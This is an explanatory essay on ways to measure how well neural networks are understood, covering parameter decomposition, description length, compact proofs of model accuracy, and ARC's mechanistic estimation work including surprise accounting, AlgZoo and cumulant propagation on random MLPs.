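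The deliberate damage prevents another kind of lookup table. For every training input, someone could invent a component that gives the right output for that input alone, and declare all the others unimportant. The description of each input would then be a single component, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. VPD also requires the unimportant components to do no harm when they are switched on in any combination, and the invented components would fail this requirement because they would interfere with one another.

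This also seems to prevent feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. With transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

The main decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 of them (2.1 percent) mattered at any one token. One subcomponent responded to "and", "or" and "but". The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same performance.

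| What is switched on | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents are thus a short description of a noticeably worse model, one that predicts about as well as the original did an eighth of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an autoencoder for a single layer of GPT-4 recovered only 10 percent on the same measure, although comparing different models this way is risky. The decomposition also has weak spots. Searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the output moderately after 20 steps (a divergence of 0.83) and drastically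 after 320 (40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues think some weakness is acceptable, because an optimiser can exploit random noise in parts the model is hardly using, and ruling this out completely would also rule out some good short descriptions, but they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

The length of a description made of 205 subcomponents also depends on what the reader already has. Each subcomponent contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so 205 of them contain between 315,000 and 787,000, compared with about 28 million weights in the matrices. All 9,972 subcomponents in the dictionary contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, which may be no shorter than the original weights. The saving comes from using only a small part of the dictionary for each token.

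Bushnaq and colleagues make this distinction explicit in a formula for grouping subcomponents into larger components:

cost = Σᵢ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

Here k is the number of components, sᵢ is how many tokens component i matters for, and rᵢ is how many subcomponents it contains. A reader who already has the whole dictionary needs only each component's index, which takes log₂ k bits. A reader who wants an explanation of a single output needs the component itself, whose length grows with rᵢ. α sets how much the second reader's needs count, and it was not tuned carefully. So even when cost is measured in bits, the best way to divide up a model depends on whether someone wants to understand one answer or the whole model.

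A more basic limitation is that a list of weights describes only part of a computation. The model also applies nonlinear functions, through which subcomponents can affect one another, and Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of these interactions. They call the length of the parameters used on a forward pass (one run of the model) "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the pass. A subcomponent's size doesn't reliably indicate how simple it is either, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share one subcomponent. The penalty on frequent use is meant to separate such mechanisms, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

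### The part of the length that depends on the reader

None of these counts includes the work of connecting the parts to ideas a person already has. That work is the second term in the split by Gauderis and colleagues, which for a model M and a method of interpretation I is

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I).

L_rep, the structural part, counts each kind of part once, plus the wiring. L_int counts the translation into human terms.

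The parity box shows how the structural part can shrink. As a single part, the box needs a table of 1,048,576 bits. As a chain of 19 identical gates, it needs a wiring list and one four-bit table that all the gates share. Six bits are enough to identify any of the 39 signals (20 inputs and 19 gate outputs), so listing the two inputs of each gate takes 228 bits. With the gate's table, the total is 232 bits. Dividing a model into ever smaller parts doesn't always help, because the wiring list grows as the parts get simpler.

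Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest explanation the method can give is never longer than L(M, I), because a receiver who has the parts, the wiring and the translation method can work out the explanation from them. Anyone who finds a compact decomposition and a short way of translating it has therefore shown that a short explanation exists. But L(M, I) is only an upper bound, so failing to find a compact decomposition doesn't show that a model needs a long explanation.

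Shortening the structure therefore reduces the total only if the translation grows by less than the structure shrinks. A decomposition that saves 500 bits of structure but needs 700 more bits of translation increases the total by 200 bits. Researchers have mostly worked on the structure, which a computer can measure and reduce without asking anyone what they understand. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people are likely to find easier, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If structures with shorter descriptions under that code are always easier to translate, then shortening the structure is guaranteed to reduce the total.

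That guarantee is only as good as the ranking. It rests on the hope that people can often understand the regularities a model uses to do a task well, which Gauderis and colleagues treat as a conjecture. Shah worries that this will fail for the most capable systems, whose concepts may be superhuman. Standard measures of length also assume a receiver with unlimited computing power. Such a receiver would see at once that the 232 bits describe parity, but a person might not.

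## The view that the cost is the work needed to check a proof about the model

Someone given the 232-bit description of the parity box still has to check that the box matches it, and testing the gates takes far less work than running every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose grading explanations of neural networks by this kind of saving. They turn an explanation into a proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy, and measure the work needed to check the proof.

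### Cost and tightness

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, which people write once, that this number can't exceed the model's true average score, whatever the weights are:

C(M) ≤ E[f(l, M(t))].

Here t is an input drawn from a stated distribution and l is the right answer. If f is 1 when the model M answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the right-hand side is M's accuracy. Running C on a particular model gives b, a lower bound on that model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the work needed to check a proof as the number of FLOPs it takes to run C, and the proof's tightness as b divided by the true accuracy.

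Two proofs about a model's accuracy require no understanding of the model. One runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the full amount of computation. The other uses the fact that accuracy can't be below 0 percent, which takes no computation and is true of every model. Between these, running the model on half its inputs and counting the rest as mistakes can prove a lower bound of up to 50 percent. Without understanding the model, then, raising the bound takes a proportional increase in computation.

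An explanation of the model should reduce the work of a proof because it allows one calculation to cover many inputs. If a model ignores the order of the numbers it reads, the prover can treat every ordering as the same case. But the prover has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a vague or mistaken explanation gives a low bound on accuracy even for a model that is nearly always right.

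Like description length, this cost leaves out the work of finding the explanation. Jason Gross said in *40* (2025), an episode of Filan's podcast, that it normally excludes the time people spend studying the network.

### The largest of K numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of them. Each model had one layer and one attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

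The models all worked in much the same way. The head gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, and copied whatever it attended to into the output. If the list contained a 12 and a 10, the 12 would get about 12 times as much attention.

They built 102 proof strategies from this explanation: brute force, one "cubic" strategy, and 100 "sub-cubic" ones that need less compute. The cubic strategy's compute grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It relies on the head taking a weighted average of its inputs. Roughly, if the model is right when the spare positions all hold a 5, and right when they all hold a 9, it will also be right when they hold a mixture. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The sub-cubic strategies also group all numbers well below the largest and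 assume the most harmful one.

The table gives average results for five of the strategies, with costs rounded to the nearest power of 2. The last column counts the values still needed to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the structure the proof assumes is right. For brute force, that means a score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values.

| Strategy | FLOPs to check | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
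|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

By these figures, the cubic proof takes about 4 million times less work than brute force and loses less than 5 percentage points. The brute-force figure seems high, though. These models have about 8,300 parameters, so running one on four numbers should take around 2¹⁶ FLOPs, and running it on every input around 2⁴⁰. The cubic proof would then take about 30,000 times less work than brute force.

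For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4 percent. Gross told Filan that the first big saving, which avoids the exponential growth of brute force, requires knowing only that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token. Everything else can be treated as error.

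### How noise loosens the bound

The explanation of how attention works is nearly exact. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and in the product the pattern "attend to larger numbers" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. But the proofs that take the least work to check have to avoid multiplying out the matrices, so they must simplify each matrix separately and bound the combined effect of whatever the simplifications leave out.

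The leftovers look like random noise, which mostly cancels, but a proof can't assume that it does. Each entry of the product is a sum over 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 paths through the matrices. If the leftovers along every path have the same size and random signs, their sum will typically be about 181 times the size of one of them (the square root of 32,768). In the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum is 32,768 times the size of one, so the prover has to allow for about 181 times as much error as is likely.

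In the trained models, Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error from simplifying the matrices separately was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and was enough by itself to make the bound trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short, readable explanation for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a person could understand everything the model has learned to do and still be unable to prove much about it without a proof that takes a lot of work to check.

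### Reading each parameter once

The models in this experiment had no multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, which is harder to summarise than a matrix multiplication because the effect of one part of a neuron's input depends on the rest.

Gross told Filan that the target is a proof that can be checked with an amount of work equal to the number of parameters plus the number of data points. Running the model on every data point takes work roughly equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of data points. For a model with 67 million parameters and a billion tokens of text, the sum is about 10⁹ and the product is about 7 × 10¹⁶.

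In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) aimed for this with a single MLP layer. Their models added two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 58 + 3 = 2. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed that description only by running the layer on every input.

The models represent numbers as angles on a circle, at a handful of frequencies k. Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron's output angle was almost exactly twice its input angle, and recognised the layer's sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral over φ from −π to π:

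∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer to a + b, so the model can add by estimating the integral and choosing the c with the highest score. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve to the estimate.

This lets us bound the layer's error with little compute. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so we can bound the error of each rectangle from its width and position. Adding up these bounds takes one pass through the 512 neurons and covers every a, b and c at once. Brute force would run the 512 neurons on all 59² = 3,481 inputs, which takes about 1.8 million evaluations.

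The bound that takes little compute limited the error to between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The real error was between 3 and 5 percent. Any bound below 100 percent is informative, but this one is more than ten times the real error in most cases, and it applies to the layer's numerical output rather than how often the model adds correctly. The explanation also applied beyond the first model. Of 151 models, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Where the approximation was good in those 100, the median bound was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a naive bound.

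Yip and colleagues recognize that their bound is loose because they have no efficient way to calculate how much the rectangles' errors cancel. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles overestimate the curve in one place and underestimate it in an adjacent one.

### Proofs from learned features

People wrote all of these proofs by hand for one kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could in principle produce such a proof for any model with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers.

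The proof starts by working out how well the model would do if the crosscoder's reconstruction were perfect. It then bounds the gap between the real and reconstructed activations, layer by layer:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l).

εₗ is the largest possible gap after layer l, and Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a gap in its input. If every layer could double the gap, an error at the start could be 1,024 times as large ten layers later.

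Bounding the new error input by input would save no work, so the proof handles features one at a time. This works only if features don't affect one another's contributions. At each neuron, the procedure therefore keeps the feature with the largest effect and counts all the others as error. The size of this error also measures how strongly features interact and shows where the crosscoder falls short as an explanation.

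The main experiment used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounted for an average of 30 percent of the total feature strength at a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction, and to 80 percent with a reconstruction error about 20 percent higher. When the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer, a penalised crosscoder retained 63 percent of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary crosscoder.

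At the penalty strength that gave the 80 percent figure, the full reconstruction of the same layer recovered only half as much of the model's performance as the ordinary crosscoder's did. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also lacks a finished treatment of attention and of the layers that rescale activations.

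The check may also take too much compute. When this work was just beginning, Gross estimated to Filan that checking how pairs of features interact would take about as many runs of the model as the number of features squared, and conceded that this might take no less compute than brute force. For 1,536 features that is about 2.4 million runs, so the method saves compute only on a dataset larger than that.

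### Whether a cheap proof shows understanding

Gross wanted a measure that nobody could satisfy with an empty explanation. Some tests of an explanation involve scrambling the parts of the network that are irrelevant according to the explanation, then checking whether the network's behaviour stays the same. "The whole network" passes such a test perfectly because it leaves nothing to scramble. "It outputs the largest number" is a very short and accurate description of a perfect model, but it leaves out how the model finds that number. Neither explanation reduces the work needed to check a proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise credit the method with rewarding both accuracy and simplicity, and say it can grade an explanation from any source.

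Some of the best evidence that the score tracks understanding comes from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues. They trained 100 small networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, then applied a proof based on their explanation to each network. The proof guaranteed nearly 100 percent accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing above 0 percent for the other half. Many of the networks in the second half turned out to depart from the explanation in specific ways, so the proof had failed on networks that the researchers didn't really understand.

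The largest-of-K results also offer some support. With the proof strategy held fixed, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation, although even for the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in tightness. Proofs that took less work to check also tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but this is weaker evidence because Gross first chose how much work checking should take and then looked for an analysis that fit that limit. Proofs with a lower limit therefore had to assume more structure.

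The algebraic trick in the table is harder to reconcile with the claim. To find the smallest possible value of a sum, a prover can minimise each term separately, but this may give a variable that appears in both terms two different values at once. The trick reduces the resulting error by moving the average of one term into the other. It doubled the accuracy proved, from 34.9 to 70.2 percent, with about the same work and the same number of unexplained dimensions. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to see where the trick would help, but someone who understood the model equally well and was worse at inequalities would have proved only half as much accuracy.

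A tight bound from a proof that takes little work to check is therefore good evidence that the explanation behind it captures how the model works. A loose bound is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the noise or the prover may have caused the looseness. A proof that is easy to check also doesn't guarantee that a person learns anything from it. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, and Gross accepts that somebody could read a compact proof and learn nothing. Gross sees that as a problem of translation, which is at least easier than not knowing whether a short explanation exists.

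By this standard, most interpretability research on language models does very badly. Gross told Filan that explaining a small part of a model on a small part of its data saves little compute, since brute force doesn't need much there either. Sparse autoencoders for single layers don't help much either, because they leave out the computation between layers.

### Whether proofs can scale

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the largest-of-K work, concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal" (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*). One reason is that a proof has to cover every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds a worst-case error, and a large network has vastly more interactions than a one-layer transformer.

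ARC also argues that it is generally hard to prove that something lacks structure. The digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each appears a tenth of the time. Similarly, researchers studying an image classifier may find a neuron that detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, and reasonably conclude that the first helps the second. To prove it, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the effect. Gross similarly compares this to explaining how a person grows, which would require showing that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could stop growth.

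Gross and colleagues answer that they offer a way to measure understanding and don't claim to have solved the problem of scaling it. They think the difficulties in proving things about networks are difficulties in understanding them. That is a fair reply about badly understood parts of a model, but a weaker one to the point about noise. If there is no short reason why the errors cancel, the proof takes a lot of work to check even though nobody has failed to understand anything.

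Gross is almost as doubtful as ARC about today's models, and told Filan not to expect proofs about unmodified deployed models that are more compact than running the model on every input except a few near-duplicates. But Gross saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change the model, for example by training away noise that does nothing, or by replacing arrangements that happen to work on average with ones that work systematically. This would still take a great deal of work, but Gross thought developers might accept that where the stakes were extremely high. For most purposes, Gross would rather have an AI write ordinary software and prove things about that software.

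ARC would keep the model and relax the standard of proof. For the same largest-of-K model, it approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but such estimates can be wrong.

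## The view that explaining a behaviour need not cost more than producing it

Approximating errors instead of bounding them is a small part of ARC's project. Paul Christiano, who rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation's plan depends on two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Training is an automatic search that finds a network's abilities. If explanations are about as easy to find, another automatic search could find them with a similar amount of compute, and the cost ratio would be near one instead of Shah's 50,000.

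Christiano thinks it very likely that the explanations exist. A simulation of billiard balls might show them gathering on one side of the table, or a search method that ought to work 1 percent of the time might work 99 percent of the time. Such results are surprising at first, but in essentially every case people have eventually understood the dynamics well enough to predict them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the expectation that such results have explanations the "no coincidence principle". Language models are the conspicuous exception. Anyone can see that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves most simple mathematics problems by testing it on them, but nobody can work out its success rate from its weights. Christiano attributes this to the size of the model rather than to anything special about machine learning.

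He puts the chance that explaining a behaviour need not take more resources than producing it at less than even. His evidence in favour is that mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. This is some support, but mathematicians could spend decades on an explanation, and the phenomena people notice by hand tend to be small, while those found by training are far more complicated.

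### Competing with random sampling

Mechanistic estimation deduces a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, from the model's structure. Unlike sampling, it does not assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model that takes n-bit inputs and returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1 for the model's average output. A mechanistic estimator with no account of the model's structure and a default guess of 0 returns 100/2ⁿ, because it does not treat the 100 known outputs as evidence about the others. It can return 1 only if it is also given an explanation of why the model always returns 1.

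Knowing a model's structure can save an enormous number of runs. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, and suppose an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to see them coincide.

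ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is more modest: mechanistic estimates never have to be worse than sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. According to the conjecture, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of its parameters has an explanation π, such that for any N the estimator takes at most about as long as N runs and satisfies

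(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / N.

The length of π may be at most proportional to the number of parameters.

The conjecture is trivial in this form, because π could contain the true average. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. A 100-bit context gives about 10³⁰ such averages, far too many to write down in π, so π has to capture something more general about the model.

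The reason to believe the conjecture is that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause, and an estimator can use that cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but does so 49 percent of the time. Detecting this by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. Then π can describe the correlation, and the estimator needs no runs. Or perhaps the output depends on only 10 of the bits and happens to be 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Then π can identify those bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases to get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work. These examples make the conjecture plausible, but both use structures that a person thought of.

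So far, π only has to exist. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, has access to every random choice that training makes, and takes at most proportionally as long. If the two take equally long, the total computing time doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100 percent and considers it a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. However, an explainer that always took 50 times as long as training would also satisfy the conjecture. The theorems about the hardness of finding circuits don't rule the conjecture out, because they concern exact answers about finished weights, whereas the explainer can follow the weights throughout training and its estimate only has to be as good as sampling.

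The effort required is low partly because nobody has to read the explanation. ARC expects π to be written in a formal language, and perhaps to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Only the estimator has to use it. Shah was estimating the effort needed for human understanding, which this approach doesn't try to provide.

The explanation π also does not have to be checkable. A training procedure might try a great many random networks and keep one with a very unlikely property. The explainer, having observed the training, can report that property but has no short proof of it, so the estimator has to use the report without verifying it. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, which would multiply its running time by the number of parameters. For the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the estimator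 could take 67 million times as long. ARC doubts that this would be practical. A regulator who receives π from a developer would therefore have to trust the developer or have access to the training run.

Another weakness is that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It has firm opinions about which methods count, but without a definition a computer can't search for estimators that qualify. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find a formal substitute. With N samples, sampling's squared error falls as 1/N. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so sampling's total squared error over all budgets is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which requires only a slight (logarithmic) advantage over sampling. The conjecture held for several problems, including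 estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula.

ARC had spent about a person-year on the idea when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The stronger conjecture is now very likely false. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only slight evidence against the principle. Even if the stronger conjecture were true, it would be an imperfect substitute for a definition of "mechanistic", because some non-mechanistic methods that spread their samples evenly also have a finite total. ARC's main conjecture therefore still relies on the term "mechanistic" without a definition of it.

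### Counting what remains surprising

Matching sampling is a practical target. For full understanding, ARC uses surprise accounting, which scores an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts how often something in it worked out by chance. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. A compact proof has a similar trade-off between the work of checking it and the tightness of its bound, but the two surprises can be added because both are in bits.

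ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as the result of a coin flip, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits.

Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits, and the total is about 107. Describing a pattern in how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond takes another 15 bits, but this alone leaves the total at about 107. It takes a further 7 bits to specify that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Together, these patterns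 make the bottom half the exact negation of the top. The OR of a value and its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains, and the total falls to 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

ARC judges whether a total surprise of 23 bits is low enough by comparing it with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates, for example, applies 10 bits of selection. ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of selection that training applied. A one-in-2⁴⁰ coincidence therefore needs no further explanation if training applied at least 40 bits of selection. The standard also allows for behaviour that has no neat explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts and no explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, the lookup table is good enough.

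### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC offers as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a model completely. ARC has spent longest on a family of recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. Their task is to give the position of the second-largest number. If h stands for the hidden neurons and x for the next number, the update is

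h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x),

and a third matrix turns the final h into a score for each position.

The smallest network in the case study reads two numbers and has two hidden neurons and 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, in which one hidden neuron finally holds x₁ − x₀ and the other x₀ − x₁, each with negative values set to 0, so the sign of the difference determines the answer. The trained network works in nearly the same way. It compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer changes, so the coefficients there have to be almost equal.

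| What ARC had to check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 entries of W_hh is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 bits |
| What the explanation leaves over | about 0 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

More than half of the surprise comes from the near-equality, at 11 bits for each region. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, because it probably took some optimization to make those coefficients agree. This is a judgement, since nobody measured the selection. The only firm limit on it is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 at 32 bits per parameter.

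ARC used the same analysis to calculate the error rate in a handful of arithmetic operations. Coefficients that differ by 1 part in 2¹¹ tilt the network's dividing line slightly away from x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong only in the two slivers between the lines. These take up 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Ten thousand random samples would have a 46 percent chance of containing no errors, and estimating the rate precisely would take tens of thousands.

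Checking every region works only because there are six. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-parameter network, which has four hidden neurons and takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to treat many regions together. The resulting estimate of the network's 98.5 percent accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure.

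The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC found that two neurons together track the largest number so far. Three more each hold the largest number minus the latest one, but two of these skip one earlier entry when finding the largest. Skipping an entry is useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the skipped entry is the largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99 percent of the time.

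This would be a respectable result by the usual standards of interpretability, since it includes named features, an account of how they arise, and a demonstration that the algorithm works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) counts it as a failure because nobody could turn it into an estimate of the network's accuracy. The other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, the approximations leave errors that grow as the neurons get more complex, and most of the hand-built network's 22 hidden neurons correspond to nothing in the trained one. ARC set matching sampling on this network as an open challenge, and said it would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo models as a major breakthrough. In May 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimation for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models".

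These results are discouraging for the bet that explaining a behaviour need not take more resources than producing it. Training a 432-parameter network takes very little compute, and several researchers couldn't explain it to ARC's standard. However, they worked largely by hand, and the bet is about an automatic method that nobody has built yet.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with fixed random weights and L hidden layers of n neurons each. The task is to use a network's weights to estimate its average output when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers.

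With one hidden layer, the network's average output has an exact formula. The input to each hidden neuron is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that can be calculated from the weights. The average of ReLU on such an input is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. An estimate from 100 random runs would typically be off by about 15 percent. The formula doesn't apply to deeper networks, because the outputs of ReLU aren't Gaussian and the next layer mixes them together.

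Wu and colleagues handle this with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the means of its neurons, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how the distribution departs from a Gaussian, and are 0 if it is Gaussian. Cumulant propagation uses cumulants up to a chosen order K and proceeds as follows.

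1. Start with the cumulants of the input, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and everything else is 0.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer. This step needs no approximation beyond the cumulants already dropped.
3. At each activation function, expand the function as a series of polynomials, and use the first terms to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
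4. After the last layer, read off the mean.

The shortened series in step 3 is accurate for pairs of different neurons, because in a wide network their covariance is typically about 1/√n and its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the method must handle repeated neurons separately and more exactly. For odd K, it must also track one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. When Wu and colleagues removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer matched sampling.

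One run of the network takes time proportional to n², so sampling reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic form of cumulant propagation matches this running time. A faster form stores the large tables of cumulants as products of smaller ones and takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and a target ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². It also leaves out constant factors, which may be large and depend on depth.

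In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the faster forms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four, the factor was around 10 to 100, and sometimes more. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L layers of n neurons, the error relative to the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. At a width of 256, going from 4 layers to 32 raises L/n from 1/64 to 1/8, which at K = 3 would make the bound 8³ = 512 times as large.

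Cumulant propagation does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the network's last activation function with a test for whether its input exceeded 3, and estimated how often the network passed. Sampling could run the network 5,695 times with the compute that cumulant propagation used, but its estimates would be worse than a guess of zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation's estimates were within 30 percent for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. ARC cares most about this kind of question, since a developer would want to know about a catastrophe that no test has ever triggered.

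Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one without showing it any inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates become less reliable as the small network's weights stop being random.

The theorem is strong evidence that deduction can beat sampling on at least some neural networks. It is much less informative about how hard it is to find explanations, because a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so π can be empty.

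### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

To improve on these methods, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd offered $150,000 in prizes over two phases. Entrants submitted programs that received a random network's weights and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. The programs could use sampling, deduction or both. AIcrowd multiplied each program's squared error by the share of the compute budget it used, or by a set minimum share if it used less. Lower scores were better. In both phases, the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

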